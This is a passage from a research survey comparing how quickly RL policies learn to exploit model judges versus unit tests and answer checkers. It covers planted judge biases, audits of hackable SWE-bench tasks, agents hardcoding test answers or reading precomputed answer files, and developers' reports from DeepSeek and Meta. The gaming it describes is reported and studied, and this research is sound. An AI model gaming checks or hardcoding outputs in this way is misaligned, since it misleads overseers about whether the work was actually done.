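| Instruction following | Warm or reassuring closing | None | – | – |

The judge model, policy and bonus size were the same throughout, yet the onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, and two biases had no effect within the normal length of training. A claim about how many steps it takes for rubric judges to fail therefore needs to specify the flaw.

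The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature is associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 5% of good answers and 9% of weaker ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.05/0.95 and 0.09/0.91. Their ratio is about 0.53, so self-praise is associated with weaker answers. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers, so training that rewards good answers also spreads the feature.

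Biases with lower odds ratios generally took longer to find. The rank correlation, computed here from the published values, is −0.83, but it rests on six runs. The analysis also doesn't separate a feature's overlap with good answers from how common the feature was initially. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy missed two of the biases because those features are rare in the relevant task.

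A larger bonus made the onset earlier, but less than proportionally. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the "feel free" closing, and from step 316 to step 262 for the three-part structure. Growth after the onset depended more on how well the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part structure correctly 66% of the time, against at least 95% for the other features. At every bonus size, the three-part structure took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses.

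The policy lost the most points to the biases it found last. The two self-praise runs lost about 10 points each, while the three runs with the earliest onset lost 3 to 6. Treating earlier onset as a sign of greater danger would have ranked the biases in nearly the reverse order.

### Flaws that help and flaws that hurt

The experiments of Egashira and colleagues on decimal sums suggest why an early exploit can do less harm than a late one. Their verifier was an exact program that also accepted any response containing a chosen phrase. To predict the outcome for a phrase, they averaged the advantage that its responses would earn from a correct verifier:

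$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^*$$

Here $S$ is the set of responses containing the phrase, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage of response $i$ when only correct answers earn reward. A positive $C$ means the phrase tends to appear in better-than-average responses.

The researchers trained OLMo3-7B once for each of 51 three-word phrases that it already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. Training with a correct verifier brought accuracy to about 0.9. Four of the phrases show the range of outcomes:

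| Rewarded phrase | Share of starting responses | $C$ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The policy learned to write "to the result" at each addition and mostly still got the sum right. Accuracy stalled because nearly every response earned full reward, so the policy had little left to learn from. With "reason step by", the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strong a sign of a wrong answer as "reason step by", but it was rarer, and correct answers replaced it.

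An exploit that overlaps with good answers therefore spreads more easily, because honest training spreads it too, but it does less damage, because the responses that contain it are often good. An exploit that conflicts with good answers usually disappears, but it can ruin the policy if it is common enough at the start. This fits the large losses from self-praise in the rubric runs, even though one experiment used a judge and the other a program.

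An exploit that works only part of the time can also be harmless. When the word "python" earned reward every time, accuracy collapsed. When it earned reward 80% of the time, training took much longer but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the policy no longer exploited it. This is probably because, under the average-advantage formula, an exploit that works half the time is worse than average once honest answers succeed more than half the time. On problems that the policy can't learn to solve, the same exploit would keep its advantage.

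Wrongly rejecting correct answers did much less harm, even in an extreme case. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. OLMo instead learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both policies got around the language restriction, but they still earned reward only for correct answers, so their accuracy rose with the training reward.

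### The same flaw with a different starting policy

Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The "python" flaw, which had ruined both of their main policies, had no effect on this model because it never wrote the word during training.

The instruction-tuned policy wasn't safer in general. When the flaw involved the word "Certainly", it stalled at a much lower accuracy than the other policies. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, its accuracy collapsed at most of the tolerances tested, whereas the others had only stalled. This is probably because it could already get nearly correct answers, so the flawed reward gave it no incentive to improve. The larger OLMo3-32B showed the same delays, plateaus and collapse as the smaller models.

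These results weaken the case for ranking verifiers using a single policy. If a policy often triggers a judge's flaw but never triggers a test suite's, the test suite will look more robust, though a policy that behaves differently could reverse the order.

### Planted loopholes in programming tasks

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest set of controlled runs, 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems with Qwen3 policies of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each run had one of two planted loopholes. In one, the policy could supply its own test function, as in Wu and Tang's experiments. In the other, the prompt showed a few example tests, and passing those alone was enough for full reward. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks, which is a much later point than the 5-point rise that Lyu and colleagues use.

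A policy that hacked more before training did not always reach this point sooner. This does not necessarily contradict the results on exposure, because the two studies count different things. For the loophole with the test function, Deng and colleagues also count attempts that earned no reward, so their initial rate is closer to $\hat p$ than to exposure. They also compare different policies and training settings, whereas the other study used exposure to rank patterns that competed within a single run.

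Their other findings agree with the exposure account. Generating more responses per problem, between 16 and 64, could make hacking start earlier, as expected if more responses mean more rewarded hacks per step. Hacking also started earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with hacks the policy has already found.

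The order of the problems, which many training reports barely mention, had a large effect on when hacking began to dominate. The researchers fitted a simple simulator to a few runs and used it to choose four new orderings. In real training, these delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings of the same problems, with the same verifier and loophole.

Onset also varies by chance. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times, changing only the random seed. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the typical error was about 24%. Most reported onsets for rubric judges come from single runs, which vary more than medians do, so a gap between step 200 for a judge and step 250 for a program could easily be noise.

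The loophole with visible examples fits the earlier finding that bugs which pass weak tests rarely spread. Among responses that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong programs were at first much more common than programs with the expected outputs hardcoded. But hardcoding, which works on any problem with visible examples, came to dominate during training.

### Difficulty and the exploit itself

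Harder tasks may also make a policy more likely to try an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five finished models three puzzle games, along with a file system that contained the hidden solution and a bug in the game's code. They set five levels of difficulty, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most models and games, the share of attempts that included a hack rose steadily with difficulty. The models were not trained during the experiment, so it did not measure onset. But a policy that starts out trying more shortcuts on hard tasks would have both higher exposure on those tasks and a larger reward for each success.

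Harder problems can also reduce hacking. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on two sets of programming problems, and every model hacked less on the harder set, LeetCode, than on HumanEval. They think the harder problems were more difficult to hack successfully. Writing a lone "{" takes no more skill on a hard problem than on an easy one, but writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem may. So the effect of difficulty depends on whether it reduces honest success more than successful hacking.

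### Judges get the harder tasks

Developers mostly use judges and rubrics for tasks that have no answer key, where fully satisfactory answers are often rare. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, the starting policy earned only about a quarter of the available credit from the strict panel. The formulas for yes-or-no rewards don't apply exactly to rubrics, which give partial credit, but an exploit is still most advantageous when honest improvement is hard to achieve.

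Comparing judges with tests as developers use them therefore also compares hard tasks with easier ones. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the same four judges, exploitation occurred in 7 of 12 runs on hard problems and in none on easier ones. If a judge graded the hard problems and a test suite with equally serious flaws graded the easy ones, the judge would look far worse, even though softness didn't cause the difference. The eventual gap between training reward and accuracy can also be larger on the harder task, because the gap can't exceed one minus accuracy.

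Difficulty also confounds some of the evidence against programs. The policies studied by Wu and Tang and by Beigi and colleagues exploited tests on difficult programming problems, while the weak tests that did little harm were for the short exercises in MBPP. Difficulty may therefore have contributed as much to some of the fastest failures of programs as it did to those of judges.

Difficulty can't explain the results of experiments that changed only the verifier. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy exploited a judge but not an answer checker on the same problems. Difficulty still limits how far such results generalize, because a policy that learns to exploit a judge's flaw when it solves a fifth of the problems might never learn to when it solves two thirds. A fair comparison therefore requires the same subject for both verifiers and a starting policy that earns reward for correct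 solutions about equally often from each.

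## Audits without training and reports from developers

Most of the training experiments used small policies, and many used short exercises. Audits can cover stronger models and more realistic tasks, because an auditor only has to run a fixed verifier on some responses and count the wrong ones it accepts. Developers' reports cover the largest training runs, though usually in a few sentences and without a control.

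### Wrong patches that pass real test suites

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) audited the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems that Shum and colleagues also used. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 saw the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the true fix, and then tried to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem.

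In Rajan's audit, 25 of the 127 patches passed, on 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the true fix or a trivial rewording of it. Rajan ran the other passing patches and the true fix on extra inputs, and counted a task as hackable only if some passing patch behaved differently from the true fix. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4% of the total. An earlier version of the audit had counted all 14, and Gupta and Joshi still quote the older rate, as 28.5%.

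Some of the accepted patches are blatantly fitted to the test. One sets the variables for an encrypted connection only when the file names match those in the test. But a patch that differs from the true fix can also be a valid alternative, so Rajan also gives a stricter count, which includes only differences on a case that the problem report describes. The table shows how much the result depends on the definition and on the attacker. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

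| Attacker | Any difference from the true fix | Difference on a case in the problem report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the true fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the true fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is closest to training, because a policy normally doesn't see the true fix. Without that fix, the attacker often solved the problem by accident, with 31% of its passing patches matching the true fix. All 49 tasks come from two software projects, so the rates may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

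A benchmark can still be hacked after careful repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a project that repaired or removed 480 of a benchmark's 731 tasks and hardened the shared grading program. Rajan then attacked 100 of the released tasks and confirmed hacks on 23. In one, the query rewriter was just a table of the 16 tested queries. The same kind of attack succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks.

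### Wrong patches that nobody wrote as an attack

A deliberate attack shows how tests can be exploited, but ordinary models may exploit them far less. Rajan attacked 112 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, and found hacks on 9 of them (8.0%). The five strongest models with downloadable patches had submitted 1,344 passing patches to the tasks that were still open, and a strict review judged only 12 of those patches wrong (0.9%).

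Results for training data are similar. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded solutions, each of which had passed its task's tests. Rajan examined 873 whose code differed from the true fix. Of these, 169 (19.4%) also behaved differently from the true fix on a case described in the problem report. A model reviewer judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873) and most of the others harmless, for instance because they only changed the order of some output. The 6.9% estimate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewer, and no person checked the verdicts.

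Auditors using other rules get much higher rates. Rajan cites TestJack, a system that writes new tests for each passing attempt and rejects 43.5% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE. The models and attempts differ, and so does the standard of proof. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that stronger tests from a project called SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%). The project's researchers first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the reference patch. A stronger test can therefore reject good code, as in the audit of MBPP.

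### Agents that can take a shortcut

Other audits leave an agent free to do the task honestly and record how often it cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 finished models multi-step jobs, such as searching logs or building a small prediction model, and graded the results with scripts. On the standard tasks, the share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions it ranged from 1.2% to 22.3%. Gupta and Joshi's range of 0% to 22.3% for this benchmark therefore combines two sets of tasks. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions, although the available exploits were the same. This agrees with the experiments on difficulty.

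Thaman counts some actions as exploits even if they earn no undeserved reward. In one task, the agent has to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, and a neighbouring folder contains a file with the precomputed answers. Reading that file counts as an exploit even if the agent's final answer is right. The exploit rate therefore reflects the agent's conduct and the opportunities in its workspace, and it can't be used as the graders' false positive rate. When Thaman reduced these opportunities by restricting file access, tightening the format checks and protecting the grading files, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

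*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave three commercial coding agents hard contest problems in a folder that also held the tests and the script that runs them. Each agent wrote test answers into its code on 0% to 2.1% of the 145 problems with a clear specification. The rate was 22% to 44% on nine other problems, whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the stated rules. That is only two to four problems per agent, so the rates are very rough. The increase looks like the effect in Wu and Tang's training runs, where policies turned to the tests when honest attempts earned too little.

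*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates of reward hacking, in tasks with deliberately planted shortcuts. Seven agents had to predict values in tables of synthetic data and raise their score on a public test set. In one task, rows from the same source, such as one device, appeared in both the training data and the public test set. An agent could look up a source's usual value instead of predicting it, which raised the public score but failed on a hidden test set with new sources. Model judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 the lowest (20.8%).

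Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiment. Among the others, the rate was 46.8%. The label is also debatable in some runs, because half of the prompts told the agent only to raise the public score, and averaging by source is a normal modelling choice for someone who knows nothing about the hidden test. But a warning against such shortcuts reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, so a misunderstanding about the goal can't explain most of the overall rate.

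### Model judges on ordinary answers

Published error rates for judges often come from answers that weren't written to deceive them. On MATH-500, for example, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Another example comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a Meta benchmark in which agents run errands in simulated phone apps. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, a judge working alone agreed with the labels 72% of the time, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83.

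These three figures determine the false positive rate. Let $\pi$ be the share of attempts that are correct. The judge accepts $0.83\pi$ correct attempts and misses $0.17\pi$. A precision of 0.53 means that it also accepts $0.83\pi \times 0.47/0.53 = 0.74\pi$ wrong ones. Its errors add up to 28% of all attempts, so

$$0.74\pi + 0.17\pi = 0.28, \qquad \pi \approx 0.31, \qquad f = \frac{0.74\pi}{1-\pi} \approx 0.33$$

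Froger and colleagues also built a mixed verifier. A program compares exact items, such as email addresses or message identifiers, and a model judge assesses only free text, such as the body of an email. The verifier's precision was 0.99 and its recall was 0.95, which by the same calculation gives a false positive rate below 1%.

A judge's error rate can be very different on text chosen to fool it. Gupta and Joshi report results from Zhao and colleagues, who gave judges single symbols and empty openers such as "Thought process:" in place of answers. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These rates, like those of Huang and colleagues, measure how often attacks succeed.

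The accuracy of model judges varies similarly when they judge code. Rajan had a model judge decide whether a newly written test would catch a particular wrong patch. Of its positive verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. In Gabor and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-5 read the agents' solutions and found every known case of cheating on the clearly specified problems, with one false alarm. Human reviewers mostly read only the solutions that some detector had flagged, so a trick that fooled every detector would be missing from the known cases. Spotting a hardcoded answer is presumably also much easier than predicting how two versions of a program will behave.

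### Why the rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to set 22.4% for tests beside 33.6% for a judge and conclude that tests are somewhat safer. The two percentages have different denominators. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at 100 tasks, and 400 of the attempts are correct. The tests accept all the correct attempts and 18 of the 600 wrong ones. An attacker, given time, can find a wrong solution that passes on 30 of the tasks. Then

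- the false positive rate is 18/600, or 3%;
- the share of passing attempts that are wrong is 18/418, or 4.3%;
- the share of hackable tasks is 30/100, or 30%.

All three describe the same test suite. The tests accept less than a third as many wrong attempts as a judge with a 10% false positive rate, but comparing the 30% with that 10% would make the tests look worse.

| Audit | Who produced the responses | What the rate counts | Rate |
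|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | An attacker shown part of the fix | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the fix | 22.4% to 57.8% |
| Rajan, DeepSWE | Ordinary agents | Passing patches judged wrong | 0.9% |
| SWE-ABS | Ordinary agents | Passing patches that stronger tests reject | 19.8% |
| Thaman, standard tasks | Agents free to cheat | Attempts with any logged exploit | 0% to 13.9% |
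| Gabor and colleagues, clear problems | Agents free to cheat | Problems with hardcoded answers | 0% to 2.1% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Agents offered a planted shortcut | Runs judged to be reward hacking | 20.8% to 76.1% |
| Judge on MATH-500 | Ordinary models | Wrong answers accepted | 33.6% |
| Froger and colleagues, judge alone | Ordinary agents | Wrong attempts accepted | About 33% |
| Zhao and colleagues, four judges | An attacker | Meaningless answers accepted | 6.0% to 80.6% |

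Only the table's two rows for judges on ordinary responses are false positive rates in the theory's sense, and the table has no equivalent rows for unit tests. A fair audit would have a judge and a test suite grade the same programs, all written by one model that wasn't trying to cheat. The exploratory part of the MBPP study came close to this, and its judges caught many errors that the weak tests missed.

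### From a static rate to a speed

Even a matched audit would not show which verifier a policy learns to exploit sooner, because Lyu and colleagues found that the onset also depends on how often the policy already produces the flawed pattern. An attacker would rate it as a serious flaw if a verifier accepted such a pattern 90% of the time. But if the policy writes the pattern once in 100,000 responses, then with 256 responses per step it earns a reward only about once in 430 steps.

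A count of hackable tasks also gives every hack the same weight. The table of 16 queries, which works on a single task, counts as much as a trick that would make any test pass.

Rajan tested whether hackability affected real scores. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of that difference arose because the hackable tasks were ones that a model could pass, honestly or not. When Rajan pooled three attack runs and compared hackable tasks with other passable ones, a modest difference remained ($p = 0.014$). The result is weak evidence about training, since these models may never have trained on such tests, but it shows that a list of hackable tasks predicts little about real scores.

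A fixed verifier's error rate can change with the model it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% without any training against it. Stronger models presumably make mistakes that are harder to spot. A judge may therefore become less reliable as a policy improves during training, even before the policy learns to exploit it. Test suites could have the same problem if stronger models write subtler bugs, but Gupta and Joshi cite no comparable measurement for tests.

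### A learned reward at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which trained R1 at large scale, states the common belief directly. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that they used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks because they had observed policies hacking such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken computing power and complicated the process. They add that a reward assigned by a model becomes "more susceptible to exploitation as training progresses".

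DeepSeek's developers had no rules for scoring responses to general requests, so they trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. They used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because they found that using it for more steps could lead to reward hacking. The evidence for this is in the article's supplement. The longer report, *DeepSeek-R1*, presents it in a single plot, where the helpfulness reward rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, falls.

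The plot fits the belief but is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The reward model was trained only on questions that involve no reasoning, and it was not meant to measure programming skill. The policy may have found responses that the reward model overrates, or it may have actually become more helpful while losing some programming skill, as can happen when training concentrates on something else. A trusted score for helpfulness on the same responses would distinguish these explanations, but the plot doesn't include one.

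There is also no matching run with tests as the reward. The closest is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the rules supported a far longer run than the 400 steps the developers allowed the helpfulness model. But the tasks differed, and the developers chose 400 steps as a precaution, so that limit doesn't show when the policy would have begun to exploit the reward. The final stage did no visible harm to the released model's programming, as its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, but rule-based rewards were still in use for the reasoning problems.

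R1-Zero, which was trained with rule-based rewards, also took shortcuts. It had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models on Thaman's standard tasks, 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but learned mostly from example responses afterwards. The two models differ in everything that followed pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show that R1-Zero exploited its own checkers during training, because a policy can train on a reliable answer checker without exploiting it and still take shortcuts later in a poorly guarded workspace.

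### An exploit in the soft part of a mixed verifier

Meta's developers used Gaia2's mixed verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the policy learned to exploit an early version. Froger and colleagues saw this in search tasks, where the agent only reads data and then sends the user one message with the answer. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code in that message. The code overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted wrong answers.

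In most other Gaia2 tasks, the agent has to make several changes, such as booking a ride or moving an appointment, and the program checks each one for the right items, order and timing. A search task has a single action, whose content is nearly all free text, so the exploit appeared where the programmatic checks constrained the policy least. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier, too, the policy exploited the judge rather than the answer checker.

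The developers fixed this with another soft check. They had the judge also assess the style of each message, whatever the task, and saw no more hacking in their follow-up experiments. This is evidence that a developer can repair a judge well enough to continue training, at least against the exploit that the policy has found. The account doesn't report a gold score or the training step at which the hacking began, so it doesn't show how fast such a judge fails. It also includes no run with a purely programmatic reward, which would be hard to build for free text.

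### What reports on frontier models can establish

METR, an organization that tests AI models, has reported cases in which leading models exploited the evaluation software or the visible tests instead of doing the task. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who survey 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*, treat these cases as examples from particular tasks and tools, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is. Thaman also cites an Anthropic study in which a model learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning in coding environments. These reports, together with the accounts from DeepSeek and Meta, show that policies exploit both kinds of verifier outside small experiments, including in developers' training systems.

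Without matched training runs, audits and developers' reports can't establish whether model judges fail sooner than unit tests and answer checks. A developer's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, may report how often the model games tests, but Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the card is authoritative only about the developer's own procedure and is not independent evidence for comparing models.

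Hacking rates in finished models also depend on what the developers did about the hacking they noticed. Meta's team patched its judge, and DeepSeek's team stopped using its helpfulness reward after 400 steps. A low rate in the final model might mean that the reward was hard to exploit, or that someone watched it closely. Cheating on tests is easier to count than exploitation of a judge, because an auditor can rerun the code or look for edited files. To count the padded medical answers that a judge overrated, an auditor must first decide what a good answer would have been. Reports of hacked tests could therefore outnumber reports of hacked judges even if judges failed more often.

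## How far the studies can be compared

In Helff and colleagues' logic puzzles, which used a program as the verifier, the training reward and the gold score diverged near step 250. In Huang and colleagues' *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a fine-tuned model judge failed near step 450. Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge and found that hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. These figures can't be used to rank the verifiers, even after allowing for task difficulty, because steps and gold scores mean different things in different studies.

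### What a training step contains

Huang and colleagues' policy wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 problems at every step, so it had written about 3.7 million by step 450. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, with 256 responses per step, the policy was exploiting its judge by step 40, after about 10,000 responses, though fine-tuning on examples of the exploits had given it a head start. Comparing the two runs by steps alone would miss most of this difference. The policies that trained on weak MBPP tests wrote only 6,400 responses in 400 steps, fewer than Huang and colleagues' policy wrote in a single step, so their 400 steps without overoptimization were a very short trial.

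Counting responses doesn't make the studies fully comparable. Huang and colleagues split each step's problems into four batches and updated the policy after each, so 450 steps meant 1,800 updates. How far an update moves the policy depends on the learning rate, any KL penalty and clipping, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability outside a set range (here 0.8 to 1.28 times its earlier value). Huang and colleagues used no KL penalty, while Mahmoud and colleagues used a small one in their rubric runs. Such settings can matter as much as the verifier. In a study of randomly flipped rewards described by Gupta and Joshi, restoring clipping raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, whereas Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points by adding a judge to the answer checker.

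The reward scale also differs, with a maximum of 10 in Helff and colleagues' study and 1 in most others. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale in a GRPO update, but a rule that defines onset by a fixed gap still depends on it. A gap of 0.1 is a hundredth of the maximum reward in Helff and colleagues' study and a tenth in most others.

The onset can be hard to determine even for a single run. Wang and colleagues estimated it with 12 pairs of thresholds, and their results for the three-part structure ranged from step 301 to step 443, although for most of their other biases the range was under 15 steps. They also gave the training log of that run to eight automated monitors, whose estimates ranged from step 121 to step 437. Helff and colleagues give only approximate steps at which their curves separate, as do Huang and colleagues.

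KL divergence would be a more comparable scale, at least between runs with the same optimization method, but few studies report it. Gupta and Joshi's proposed list of what every study should report includes a gold score beside the training reward and results for both the best and the final checkpoint, but not KL divergence or the number of responses per step.

### What the gold score misses

Researchers have used a second judge, a panel of judges, extra tests and exact programs as gold scores. The errors of these measures distort the apparent amount of hacking in opposite directions. Let $h$ be the share of responses that earn reward but are wrong, and $c$ the share that earn reward and are correct. If the gold measure accepts a fraction $g$ of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction $m$ of the correct ones, the measured share of wrongly rewarded responses is

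$$h(1-g) + cm$$

instead of $h$. With extra tests, $m$ can be the larger problem. In the MBPP experiment, 8.8% of responses passed the weak tests and failed the extra ones, but only 47.57% of those contained wrong code. The true share was therefore about 4.2%, and faulty or overly strict gold tests accounted for the rest.

With a gold judge, the larger problem is $g$. It was close to 1 for the refusals in Liu and colleagues' study, so severe hacking looked like success. Huang and colleagues checked their gold judge, GPT-4o, by having two people grade 1,000 answers, and agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But those were ordinary answers, not the gibberish a policy produces after learning to hack. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of meaningless answers. At that rate, Huang and colleagues' measurement would miss about one hack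 in seven, so the judge they used in training probably failed at least as badly as their curves show.

A panel helps less than its size suggests, because judges make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. For $n$ equally correlated votes, the usual formula for the effective number is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

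where $\rho$ is the correlation between two judges' errors. Nine votes worth two imply that $\rho$ is about 0.44, and a panel of three with that correlation would be worth about 1.6 votes. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had three members. High agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. The two judges that labelled agents' behaviour for Prasad and colleagues agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 23 cases where they agreed, mostly chosen for difficulty, people confirmed their verdict in only 18.

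Sometimes the reward and the evaluation overlap by design. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), some policies earned a bonus when a judge rated their responses highly, and one evaluation metric used the same judge prompt. These policies generally scored higher on that metric, but a method without a judge beat them on 10 of 11 metrics with one model and 7 of 11 with another. Using the shared metric as the gold score would have led to choosing the wrong method.

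Gold scores from answer checkers also vary. In an audit by Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites of reference answers. Two studies could therefore report different accuracies for the same policy.

On balance, these errors probably make judges look safer relative to programs than they are. Gold judges tend to miss exploitation of training judges, while strict gold tests can label correct code as hacking. But when the training tests and gold tests share a flaw, the gold tests miss hacking that exploits it. Exact gold scores avoid both problems, but most studies that have them, including the one by Helff and colleagues, trained policies on a program.

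### Small models and single runs

Most judges in the direct comparisons had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and several had extra training as graders. Their results may not apply to larger judges. When Huang and colleagues submitted empty explanations to general-purpose Qwen2.5 judges, the 14-billion- and 72-billion-parameter judges accepted none, but the 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 16.6%.

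The policies were small too. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, they rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Some also trained other models, but few results have been repeated across several model families. The Qwen results may therefore depend on traits specific to that family, such as how often its models produce a given exploit before training.

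Many of the results come from one run, partly because each run takes so much computing. Huang and colleagues needed 32 high-end processors for about three days per run. Liu and colleagues needed 64 for about five days, half of them to run a reasoning judge. Helff and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Mahmoud and colleagues also ran their main settings once. But Moya and colleagues used five seeds for each method on their small digit task, and Wu and Tang did the same for LeetCode.

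A single run can show that hacking is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often to expect it. Li and colleagues' judge failed in five of ten runs, so one run would have missed the failure half the time. Even five runs without hacking are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%. The good results for judges are especially weak evidence because Arunkumar and colleagues' Claude Haiku judge and Plesner and colleagues' larger judge each had one run.

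Failures are probably easier to publish than uneventful runs. Gupta and Joshi's search covered topics such as "reward hacking of unit tests" and the vulnerabilities of model judges. A developer who trains successfully against a judge has little reason to describe the run in those terms. The proportion of published studies that report hacking therefore can't be used to estimate how often verifiers fail, and it isn't clear whether the bias is greater for judges or programs.

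### Accuracy gains from random rewards

A policy can improve even if its reward carries no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, rewarding each response at random with 50% probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. The random and wrong-answer rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data had been collected, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

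Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which can strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Such responses were 60.9% accurate before training and the others 28.0%, and training with uninformative rewards increased their share from 65% to over 90%. That shift can explain only part of the gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a 90% share would give

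$$0.90 \times 60.9 + 0.10 \times 28.0 = 57.6$$

or about 8 of the 21 points.

Another explanation is that the model had memorized the benchmark. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model completed none on a benchmark released later. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady gains. They also found that the official chat template lowered the model's starting score, so much of the apparent gain only made up for that loss. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good standard prompt.

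Memorization doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards could improve some OLMo models on synthetic problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that such gains come from the strength of the starting model, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. But when Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same responses and random rewards, the later version gained more, so the quality of the responses can't be the only cause. The gains also varied greatly by seed. In one set of 16 runs, the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points.

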